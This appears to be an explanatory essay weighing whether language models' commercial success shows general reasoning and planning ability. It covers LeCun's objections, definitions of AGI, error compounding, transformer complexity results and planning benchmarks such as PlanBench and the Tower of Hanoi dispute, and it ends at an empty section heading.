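# Does the commercial usefulness of language models show general reasoning and planning ability?

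## The dispute and its terms

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and businesses pay to use them for drafting documents, answering customers and writing software. Some people in the industry take this success as a sign that the models can reason and plan in general, roughly as an educated adult can. Others agree that the models are useful but deny that their usefulness shows such an ability.

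Yann LeCun belongs to the second group. He won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which builds a different kind of system. In March 2026 he told *Wired* that language models are becoming really good at generating code and will probably become more useful wherever code generation helps. He added that "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", a remark reprinted in The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

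In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble reports that he made the same distinction, telling her that there is a market for the models but that they will not take anyone to human-level intelligence. He treats coding and mathematics as special cases because manipulating symbols is more or less the reasoning itself in those fields, so he infers little from success there about tasks that need common sense or planning. At Davos in January, Fortune (2026) reported, he noted that systems can pass the bar exam and write code, but there are still no domestic robots. He objects to what investors expect. Brown University (2026) quotes him on the hundreds of billions of dollars invested in an industry that counts on language models reaching human-level intelligence, an expectation he called "complete BS".

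LeCun has a stake in the answer, since AMI raised $1.03 billion to build world models, which predict what an action will do to the world. So do several people on the other side. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that language models run on. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reported Huang's claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists, and added that no one can agree on what the term means. Daniela Amodei is president of Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) lists her among those who think that some commercial models have reached a kind of AGI, and also reports her remark that Claude codes about as well as Anthropic's top engineers. The dispute is over whether a skill that companies pay for, such as coding, shows general ability.

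The most developed academic case that artificial general intelligence has arrived is a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026 by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in fields from philosophy to machine learning. They define general intelligence by breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within each). They do not require perfection or mastery of everything, since no individual person has either. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their evidence as three increasingly demanding tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues argue that the best language models already meet the first two.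 In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that people infer intelligence in one another from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and that the same standard should apply to machines.

This argument does not rely on profit. Johnson reports that the four regard speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence, not as part of its definition. They agree with LeCun on profitability, since he also separates whether the models have a market from how intelligent they are.

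A view between the two camps holds that the ability is real but uneven, or "jagged". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored models on ten equally weighted broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, giving GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores date from October 2025 and describe models that are no longer current, but the method is still useful because it can show a gap that an average over practical tasks would hide. Melanie Mitchell makes the related point in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in today's AI systems.

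### Language models, reasoning models and agents

To train a language model, developers start with a large body of text, including web pages, books and transcripts. They feed a passage to a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network estimates how likely each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. A separate program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the original, and the process repeats with other passages. To produce text, the trained network predicts a token, adds it to the passage and predicts again. Developers usually train the network further to follow instructions, partly using the judgements of people who compare its answers.

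A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained further, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The model attempts a problem many times, and the training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This is easiest when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and code. That is a second reason, besides LeCun's, not to treat programming as a typical task.

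An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, where it acts, sees the result and acts again. A coding agent might open a file, change a line, run the project's tests, read the error message and change the line again. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and prompts. A firm that buys a coding agent buys both the model and the harness, and when the agent does good work, some of the credit may belong to the harness or to the engineer who divided the job into manageable pieces.

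### What counts as planning

Researchers who test planning define a planning task as a starting state, a set of actions with known conditions and effects, and a goal. This is narrower than the everyday sense of a plan, which can be anything from a shopping list to a corporate strategy.

Take a van and a parcel, both at a depot. The goal is that the parcel be at a shop. There are three kinds of action:

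- Load: possible if the van and the parcel are in the same place. Afterwards the parcel is in the van.
- Drive: possible from wherever the van is to a place with a road to it. Afterwards the van is there, with whatever it carries.
- Unload: possible if the parcel is in the van. Afterwards the parcel is wherever the van is.

A plan is valid if each action can be carried out when its turn comes and the goal is true at the end. Suppose a van must take a parcel from a depot to a shop. The plan "load, drive to the shop, unload" is valid. "Drive, load, unload" fails at its second step because the van is at the shop and the parcel is still at the depot. "Load, drive" can be carried out, but it leaves the parcel in the van outside the shop. A plan can therefore contain all the right words and still fail, and a simple program can detect this without understanding deliveries.

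Finding a valid plan and finding the shortest one are different problems. If the van drives to the shop, returns empty, and only then loads, drives and unloads, the plan takes five actions instead of three but is still valid. With ten parcels for ten shops, a simple routine always works if the van can get to each shop and back: take one parcel, deliver it, and come back for the next. With direct roads between all the places, this takes 39 actions. Loading all ten parcels first, if the van has room, would take only 30. If roads join only some of the places, the order of the stops also affects the plan's length, and ten stops have 3,628,800 possible orders. A system that reliably finds a valid plan may still be poor at finding the shortest, and it will look worse at planning on a test that counts only shortest plans than on one that accepts any valid plan.

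No system does well at every planning task. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) points out that even classical planning, where every effect is known in advance, quickly becomes intractable in the worst case. People get by because their surroundings have a structure they can exploit. Whether language models can plan therefore depends on the task, the length of the plan, and how much help they get.

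### Two senses of general intelligence

Some definitions of general intelligence concern what a system can do, and others concern how readily it learns. The *Nature* paper uses the first sense, competence across many tasks. François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, proposed the second in 2019. Goldfeder and colleagues quote his definition of a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with allowance for its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation.

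A system can satisfy the first definition and fail the second. A developer might train a model on a million worked examples of each of a thousand office tasks, until it does all of them at expert level. If a clerk can then learn a new kind of task from ten examples while the model needs another million, the model is broadly competent but learns very slowly. ARC Prize, which runs Chollet's tests, says for this reason that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited training data, and that this masks how well the system generalises by itself. In the extreme case, a system could perform well without learning anything. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, describes a look-up table so large that it holds a good reply to every possible typed input. Such a table would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent.

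The *Nature* article responds to the objection about slow learning by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery is just as good a player as one who took a single year. This is true of chess and is a good defence of the first definition, but it does not address the second, under which the speed of learning is at issue.

LeCun's position is harder to classify than his interviews suggest. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even people lack general intelligence. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary program beats him. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited amounts of all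 three, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. They would drop the term AGI and measure how fast a system acquires new skills on useful tasks. LeCun can therefore call language models very useful without conceding that they learn new skills quickly.

The choice of definition can change whether a system counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under the family that measures task performance. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement. The result for the economic family was undecided because there wasn't enough evidence that the systems replace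 labour. OpenAI's charter uses an economic definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under that definition, commercial success is close to direct evidence of general intelligence, but the term then implies little about how a system plans or learns.

### From usefulness to general ability

The public argument conflates whether language models are useful, whether they can plan, and whether they are generally intelligent. The answers can differ. AlphaFold is extremely useful but only predicts the structures of proteins. A classical planner, a program that searches through possible states until it reaches the goal, can solve the delivery task but cannot hold a conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten headings and count planning as one of five abilities under one of them, so a system could fail at planning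 completely and still score above 90% for general intelligence.

Those who reason from commercial success to general ability seldom set out the steps. A fair version would be this:

1. Language models, often running as agents, do a large amount of valuable work, above all in programming.
2. That work cannot be done without reasoning and planning.
3. The reasoning and planning come from the model, and not from the people who direct and correct it or from the harness.
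4. What the model can do in this work carries over to problems unlike those it trained on.

Therefore, language models have general reasoning and planning ability.

Figures for productivity, adoption and revenue are relevant to premise 1. They are relevant to premise 3 only when firms also record how much their staff check and correct the models' output.

Premise 2 probably holds for a software project that would take an engineer a week, but it is doubtful for a short function that resembles thousands already in public code. Long work tasks are the natural evidence here because an early mistake has more chances to ruin what follows. They also make premise 3 less certain, since the same model may do better or worse in a different harness. Controlled tests on formal planning problems can show more about the model itself. In the simplest form, the model gets a puzzle like the one with the van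 and writes a plan without tools or human help, and a validator checks every step. Such a test measures planning directly, regardless of whether anyone would pay for the result.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. People don't state it when judging a human programmer, because experience with people supports it. Mitchell notes that exams written for humans assume the candidate has not memorised large portions of the internet, which may not hold for a language model. Maudlin adds that inferring intelligence from behaviour requires considering everything known about how the behaviour came about, so the same answers can be good evidence in a person and weak evidence in a machine. Researchers examine this premise by testing models on unfamiliar problems and by studying whether skill at programming improves performance elsewhere. LeCun accepts premise 1 but rejects premise 4. Those who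 call the ability jagged would accept premise 4 for some kinds of problem but not others.

Even if all four premises hold, they establish general intelligence only in the sense of broad competence. Establishing it in Chollet's sense would also require knowing how much experience the model needed to learn each new task. If a premise fails, the conclusion loses this support but could still be true, since a model could plan very well and earn no money. Theoretical arguments against planning by language models are objections to the conclusion itself. LeCun argues that the models cannot predict the consequences of their actions. If he is right, at least one premise must be false, however well the products sell.

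## Theoretical arguments about whether language models can plan

### Compounding errors

In March 2023, LeCun presented a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" at a debate at New York University. Autoregressive models generate text one token at a time. His argument assumes that each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and that a single mistake ruins the result. The probability that all n steps succeed is then (1 − e)^n, which falls towards zero as n grows. If e is 0.001, a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and a task of 10,000 steps succeeds less than once in 20,000 attempts.

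The arithmetic is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. The assumption that any mistake ruins the whole task is the easier one to attack. Programmers often make mistakes, and their compilers and tests catch many of them. If a compiler, a test or the model itself catches and repairs 95% of the errors, only one step in 20,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the 1,000-step task succeeds about 95% of the time. The success rate still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but 20 times more slowly.

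The chance of being correct need not fall to zero as a task gets longer if errors can be repaired. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) prove a bound for this case in *Planning with Transformers*. Suppose a correct state becomes wrong with probability e at each step, and a wrong state becomes correct again with probability at most c. Errors and repairs balance in the long run, so the chance of being correct at any given step is at most c/(c + e). With e = 0.001 and c = 0.019, that limit is 95%, whether the task has run for ten thousand steps or a million. Whether errors can be repaired depends on the task. A programmer can fix a faulty function a week after writing it but can't restore a deleted database that has no backup.

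LeCun's formula also gives the length of task that a model finishes half the time. Setting (1 − e)^n equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln(0.5), so n = ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e). For a stricter target, such as nine successes in ten, 0.9 replaces 0.5.

| Error rate per step | Steps finished half the time | Steps finished nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 21 |
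| 0.1% | 693 | 105 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Halving the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% doubles the length of task that a model can complete half the time, although accuracy on single steps rises only from 99% to 99.5%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. So the formula that LeCun used against language models also helps their defenders, provided the error rate keeps falling. The research group METR reports a similar measure of task length, in hours of human work. However, the tasks a model can complete nine times in ten are less than a sixth as long as those it can complete half the time.

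The formula also assumes that errors are independent. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), it is accurate when steps fail independently and less accurate otherwise, and there are reports of error rates that fall partway through a text. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) treats the formula as an aid to intuition, because one correct step may determine many later ones and one wrong assumption may cause a cascade of errors. According to the paper, cascades should make a flawless result rarer than the formula predicts. That is wrong if the average error rate stays the same, because cascades concentrate the errors in fewer runs. If 100 runs contain 100 errors in total and all of them occur in ten runs, the other 90 are flawless, whereas one error in each run would leave none flawless.

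Error cascades, in which earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, weaken the reply that models can repair their mistakes. They don't change LeCun's formula, because it already treats the first mistake as fatal. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a qualitative sketch of how much cascades could matter for a model that is expected to recover. If every earlier error adds a little to the later error rate, with a coefficient c, the rate at step t is the starting rate times (1 + c)^(t−1). With c = 0.001, it would grow 2.7-fold over 1,000 steps. Nobody has fitted c to data, but Sinha and colleagues did measure whether the effect exists.

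### An experiment with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion weights, and answered without writing out any steps. All but the smallest in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet the accuracy of the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that drop, so the model's error rate had clearly risen after the first turn.

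The team tested whether the models were failing because the input grew longer or because of their own earlier mistakes. They rewrote the conversation so far, filling it with correct totals or with a chosen share of wrong ones, and then checked accuracy at turn 100. Both causes mattered, since accuracy fell even when the history had no errors and fell further the more errors it had. Larger size helped only with the effect of length. Three models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they still got worse as the share of errors rose. The team calls this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. A plausible cause is that a network trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a text full of errors with more errors.

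Reasoning models in the Qwen3 family stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because their reinforcement learning rewards correct answers over likely continuations, or because their earlier reasoning steps were no longer in the input. Telling a model to re-check its old totals worked less well. Gemma3 improved at first but then filled its context window, and Qwen3 often made mistakes while re-checking.

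The team also read annotated records of failed agent runs on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, and that doing well on the running-total task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, which involve many possible actions and often several good plans.

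The models in this experiment had the plan at every turn and still failed, so a low score on a planning test may reflect mistakes in carrying out a plan rather than an inability to make one. For example, if a model knows the right procedure for a puzzle but makes a mistake on move 200, a validator will mark its plan invalid.

A further test measured how many numbers the models could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of weights or more, managed no more than six. With written steps, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These three models date from 2025, and their ranking is out of date. The difference made by written steps has a theoretical explanation.

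### What a transformer can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on information from other positions, weighted by their computed relevance. Each pass produces one token and uses the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard.

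This limits what a transformer can do in one pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) recounts earlier proofs that one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC0, which are those solvable by circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size built from AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Most computer scientists believe that no such circuits can determine, for maps of every size, whether the delivery van can reach the shop along one-way roads. This has not been proved. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that nobody has ruled out that TC0 contains every problem an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time (a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). The limit also concerns maps that grow while the network stays the same, so it does not prevent a large transformer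 from handling every map of, say, 20 places.

Transformers can solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps, because each new token goes back in as input and the next pass can build on it. Merrill and Sabharwal work out how much this adds for an input of length n. If the number of steps is proportional to the logarithm of n, it adds little and is not enough to solve the road-map problem. With steps proportional to n, a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a simple device that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed set of states. Steps proportional to n² are enough to solve the road-map problem. If the number of steps can be any polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

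In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each machine step. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, which the transformer replaces with its own output, a record of the machine's past steps. To find the symbol in the current cell, the transformer adds up all past movements along the tape to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was at that cell, and reads what it wrote there.

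*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for any limit of r steps, where r is at least the input length n, raising the limit to r^1.01 lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before. The same holds for any exponent above 1, and the proof does not rely on unproven assumptions about TC0. A developer who caps the length of a model's written steps therefore also restricts which problems it can solve, at least for inputs that keep growing.

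These results concern what a model could do with some setting of its weights, and they don't show whether training ever finds that setting. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also relies on an idealised form of attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that later work has extended the Turing-machine result to ordinary attention, but they still call relating such theorems to real trained models a central challenge for the field.

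Planning is computationally hard for any system. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied tasks written in STRIPS, a notation that lists each action's conditions and effects. He proved that deciding whether a task has any valid plan is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve the problems in this class with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but it may need an enormous amount of time. The result holds even when every action has only two conditions and two effects. Bylander adds that it applies whether the planner is deliberative, reactive, hierarchical or anything else.

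Unless PSPACE equals P, which almost nobody expects, a transformer that writes out a polynomial number of steps will fail on some planning tasks. The same is true of every classical planner that must finish in polynomial time, and presumably of people, so critics cannot use this limit against language models in particular. The limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass is specific to transformers, but it applies when the model answers at once, not when it writes out enough steps.

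A problem's worst-case difficulty is also a poor guide to its typical difficulty. Blocksworld, a standard test in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, is easy if any valid plan will do, because the arm can put every block on the table and then build the target stacks from the bottom up. A slightly modified version falls into one of Bylander's tractable classes. Finding the shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Long plans can be easy to find too. The Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one, takes 2^n − 1 moves for n disks. With 20 disks that is 1,048,575 moves, but a three-line rule generates them all.

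### Retrieval in place of planning

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who has spent his career on automated planning, argued in Communications of the ACM in 2023 that language models do not plan in the usual sense. He said they perform "universal approximate retrieval", producing text that resembles solutions in their training data.

Kambhampati divides planning into two parts. The first is knowing which actions exist, what they require and what the usual recipes are. The second is assembling this knowledge into a plan whose steps do not interfere with each other. He grants that models are very good at the first part, and thinks that many papers mistake it for the second. For example, "load, drive, unload" is the right recipe for delivering each of two parcels, but if a van has room for only one, a plan that begins by loading both will fail. Nobody discovers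 such conflicts in a wedding plan that is never carried out. His main evidence was that GPT-4's score on planning tasks fell sharply when he replaced the names of objects and actions, a change that makes no difference to a classical planner.

Kambhampati argued that when a model does well after training on planning problems, the training has merely turned planning into retrieval. No score could count against this claim unless one says in advance what retrieval could not do, such as solve the same kind of task under new names or with far more objects than any training example had. Futuhi and Sturtevant ran a partial test of this kind. They trained small transformers from scratch to carry out one planning instruction at a time, while a surrounding program fed back only the relevant text, and the models solved more than 99% of new Blocksworld problems. This rules out the copying of whole solutions,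 but the models had trained on problems of every size in the test, so the result doesn't show that the method works on larger problems.

Training has also changed since 2023. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) describes the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models as compiling the signal from an external answer-checker into the weights. This training gives a model feedback on whether its answers work, which human text alone could not provide. But it doesn't guarantee that the model's answers to new problems are correct, because no checker inspects those answers unless someone adds one.

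### Can a model check its own plan?

Many proposals for better planning let a model criticise its draft and try again. This only helps if the model judges plans better than it writes them. For many problems, such as sudoku, checking a solution is easier than finding one, but Kambhampati argued in Communications of the ACM that this applies to systems that actually work the problem out. A system that guesses at a plan may also guess when checking it. He would have an external program check the plans, an arrangement he calls LLM-Modulo.

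Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, show that whether a transformer trained only on short plans can learn to judge long ones depends on the kind of task. They prove, under a formal model of training, that it can if every effect listed for an action changes something whenever the action is carried out. The van task meets this condition because the parcel can be loaded only when it is outside the van and unloaded only when it is inside. A checker can therefore locate the parcel by counting the loads and subtracting the unloads, and attention is well suited to counting.

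If a lamp's "on" button can be pressed while the lamp is already lit, three presses of "on" and one of "off" could leave it in either state, depending on the order, so the checker has to find the last press that changed the lamp's state. Sarrof and colleagues prove that their guarantee does not cover some tasks with this feature, and in practice transformers tend to fail on longer inputs in those tasks. Many standard planning benchmarks do not allow such redundant actions, so a model that checks its own plans well on them may do worse on tasks that do. The theorem also covers only transformers trained specifically to check plans, and general language models are not trained that way.

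Kambhampati and colleagues also warn against treating the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer as a record of its thinking. They do not dispute that writing this text improves the answers. But training usually rewards only the final answer, so nothing requires the earlier steps to be correct or to lead logically to that answer. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 emphasized an "aha" in the model's text, as though it marked a sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues object that the model has no hidden state that could change at that moment, and that the only difference on the next pass is one more token in the input.

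Their warning is compatible with the theorems about written steps. In those proofs, the extra tokens store intermediate results for later passes, and they could do so in a private code as well as in English. An explanation above a plan, whether persuasive or muddled, is therefore poor evidence of whether the model planned, but the plan itself can be checked step by step.

### The data argument

LeCun also argues that text cannot supply most of what people know about the world, which they learn by seeing it and acting in it. A large language model trains on roughly 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or 60 to 90 trillion bytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 115 trillion bytes through the eyes alone, somewhat more than the model got from a large part of all public text. In a 2025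 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called for systems that learn world models from sensory input, including intuitive physics from video, and use them to plan actions.

But the number of bytes in a signal doesn't measure how much anyone can learn from it. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 7.2 billion bytes, as much as 2.4 billion tokens of text, and learns almost nothing. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while a page of text is already a summary by someone who has observed the world. People blind from birth receive no visual data and still learn to plan. LeCun's own research also weakens the argument from bytes. V-JEPA 2, a video model his group at Meta released in June 2025, trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times the waking life of a four-year-old. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings,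 it could direct a robot arm to pick up and place objects in unfamiliar laboratories. This is a real achievement for learning from video, but a four-year-old can do far more, so the child's advantage can't come from the number of bytes.

The premise is also outdated, since the leading commercial models now train on images as well as text. That weakens the claim that they lack sensory data, although training on images still differs from acting and observing the results.

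Even if the data argument is correct, it would not apply to all planning. In a formal planning task, every condition and effect is written down, so a solver needs no experience of real vans or blocks. Much programming is similar, because the code and the error messages are text. The argument matters most where nobody has written down the effects of actions, as in a kitchen or on a building site. It gives LeCun a reason to expect models to be weak in those settings, but not to expect them to fail at Blocksworld.

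### What is left for experiment

Mathematics can set limits on what planners can do. Unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is wrong, no planner can solve every planning task quickly. A transformer that must answer immediately is also more limited than one that can write out its work first. Neither result predicts how a particular model will handle a task with ten parcels and ten shops.

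How much a model's errors build up over a long plan has to be measured. It depends on how often the model errs when every earlier step was right, how often it errs after a mistake, and what share of its mistakes it corrects without help. The dispute over whether models retrieve plans also depends on measurement, now that both sides can say what evidence would count. A model that has learned a general procedure should still succeed when the objects have new names and outnumber those in its training examples, apart from slips in execution, whereas a model that retrieves should succeed less often after either change.

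## Controlled tests on formal planning problems

Researchers can change the names or number of objects in a formal planning task and leave everything else the same. A program can generate thousands of new tasks, so a model is unlikely to have seen their solutions. Adding blocks, parcels or vehicles makes the tasks harder. A validator checks each plan step by step, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is good.

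Researchers usually write formal planning tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file lists the possible actions with their conditions and effects. A task file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. VAL, a widely used validator, reads both files and the proposed plan, then reports the first step that fails.

### A three-block example

In Blocksworld, a robot hand moves one block at a time. A block is "clear" when nothing sits on it. There are four actions:

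- Pick up a block from the table: possible if the block is clear and the hand is empty.
- Put a block down on the table: possible if the hand holds it.
- Stack one block on another: possible if the hand holds the first and the second is clear.
- Unstack one block from another: possible if the first sits on the second and is clear, and the hand is empty.

Suppose blocks A and B stand on the table and C sits on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

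| Step | Valid plan | Invalid plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Unstack C from A |
| 2 | Put down C | Put down C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Pick up A |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Stack A on B |
| 5 | Pick up A | Pick up B (rejected: A sits on B) |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Stack B on C (never reached) |

Both plans contain the same six actions. The invalid one puts A on B too early, which achieves half of the goal and blocks the other half. The validator stops at step 5 because B is not clear. Kambhampati was referring to this kind of conflict between steps when he argued that knowing the usual recipes is not enough for planning.

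Obfuscation replaces every meaningful name with a random string. For example, "unstack", "put down" and "pick up" might become "vrel", "nulf" and "jop", and blocks A, B and C might become "q3", "t8" and "w5". The valid plan then begins "vrel w5 q3, nulf w5, jop t8". If "dax" stands for "clear", the validator rejects the invalid plan at the same step as before, because "dax t8" is false. A classical planner never uses the meanings of the names, but a model that relied on having read about stacking blocks must now work from the listed conditions and effects alone.

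### PlanBench and the first reasoning models

Kambhampati's group released PlanBench, a collection of planning tests, in 2022. The group kept testing new models on one part of it, 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) lists the scores up to that year. Given the tasks in English without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600. LLaMA 3.1 405B, the best of the models without special training in reasoning, solved 376. On an obfuscated version of the same tasks, GPT-4 solved one and LLaMA five.

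GPT-4 solved only 10% of the tasks even when the team told it what each obfuscated name stood for. Language models translate well, so a model that can plan in Blocksworld should have been able to translate the task, solve it and translate the plan back.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It solved 587 of the 600 ordinary tasks (97.8%), but only 52.8% of the obfuscated ones. When the names were completely random strings, it solved 37.3%. The random-string version also presented the tasks in PDDL, so the change of names alone may not explain the drop from 52.8% to 37.3%.

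The size of a problem affected o1-preview's accuracy as much as the names used in it. The model solved 23.6% of 110 ordinary tasks with 6 to 20 blocks, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that the preview version had a cap on the length of its reasoning, which may have lowered this score. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 tasks, with or without obfuscation, in about a quarter of a second each. o1-preview took 40 seconds to attempt an ordinary task, at a cost of 42 cents.

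On this evidence, Kambhampati's account still looked strong. Models trained to reason had nearly solved the standard test, but their new ability depended heavily on familiar names and short plans. As late as July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine models with Fast Downward in five domains and found that none of the models planned robustly. They did worst when a plan had to coordinate shared resources.

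### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of adjustable size: the Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld, a river crossing and a game of jumping checkers. In each puzzle, accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size. For the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves. Newspapers took these results as proof that reasoning models do not reason.

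Near that point, the models wrote fewer reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, although they were well below their token limit. They still failed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt included the solution procedure and they only had to carry out the steps.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied within the month that the tests had counted practical limits as failures of reasoning. One objection was that a model that has to list every move may reach its output limit before it finishes, and some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short.

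The evidence does not support the output limit as the main explanation for the models' failures. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens a move, and the models could write 64,000. Even a twelve-disk solution would fit. Lawsen grants that the collapse came well below the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short. But in a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move usually came at about move 40 of 255 for eight disks, and within the first 100 of 1,023 for ten. Stopping early would not explain these errors, because a shortened list would still be correct up to the point where it ended.

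In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether answer length explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and restarted it from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, even though no single answer was long.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. Since this program is a standard exercise, a model may have recalled it. The result still shows that the models had the right rule available, and the Apple team's experiment, which gave models the procedure, suggests that finding the rule was not the obstacle. The Tower of Hanoi results, like the running-total experiment of Sinha and colleagues, are therefore mainly evidence about carrying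 out a plan.

A constant error rate per move cannot explain these failures, however. If half the runs on eight disks had gone wrong by move 40, the same error rate would produce a mistake in about 42% of the runs on five disks, which take 31 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost perfectly. It also got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. Its error rate per move apparently depended on the size of the puzzle, which is odd for a system that follows the same rule throughout.

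Lawsen correctly objected that the Apple team had counted the models' failures on versions of the river crossing puzzle that cannot be solved. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot cross. The revised paper drops those versions but keeps its conclusion, because the models already failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 crossings.

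Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the river-crossing test using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but had trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. A larger boat allows many workable orders of crossing, so a puzzle with more pairs can be easier. A plot of accuracy against puzzle size can therefore mislead, even when every puzzle is solvable.

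### Language models against competition planners

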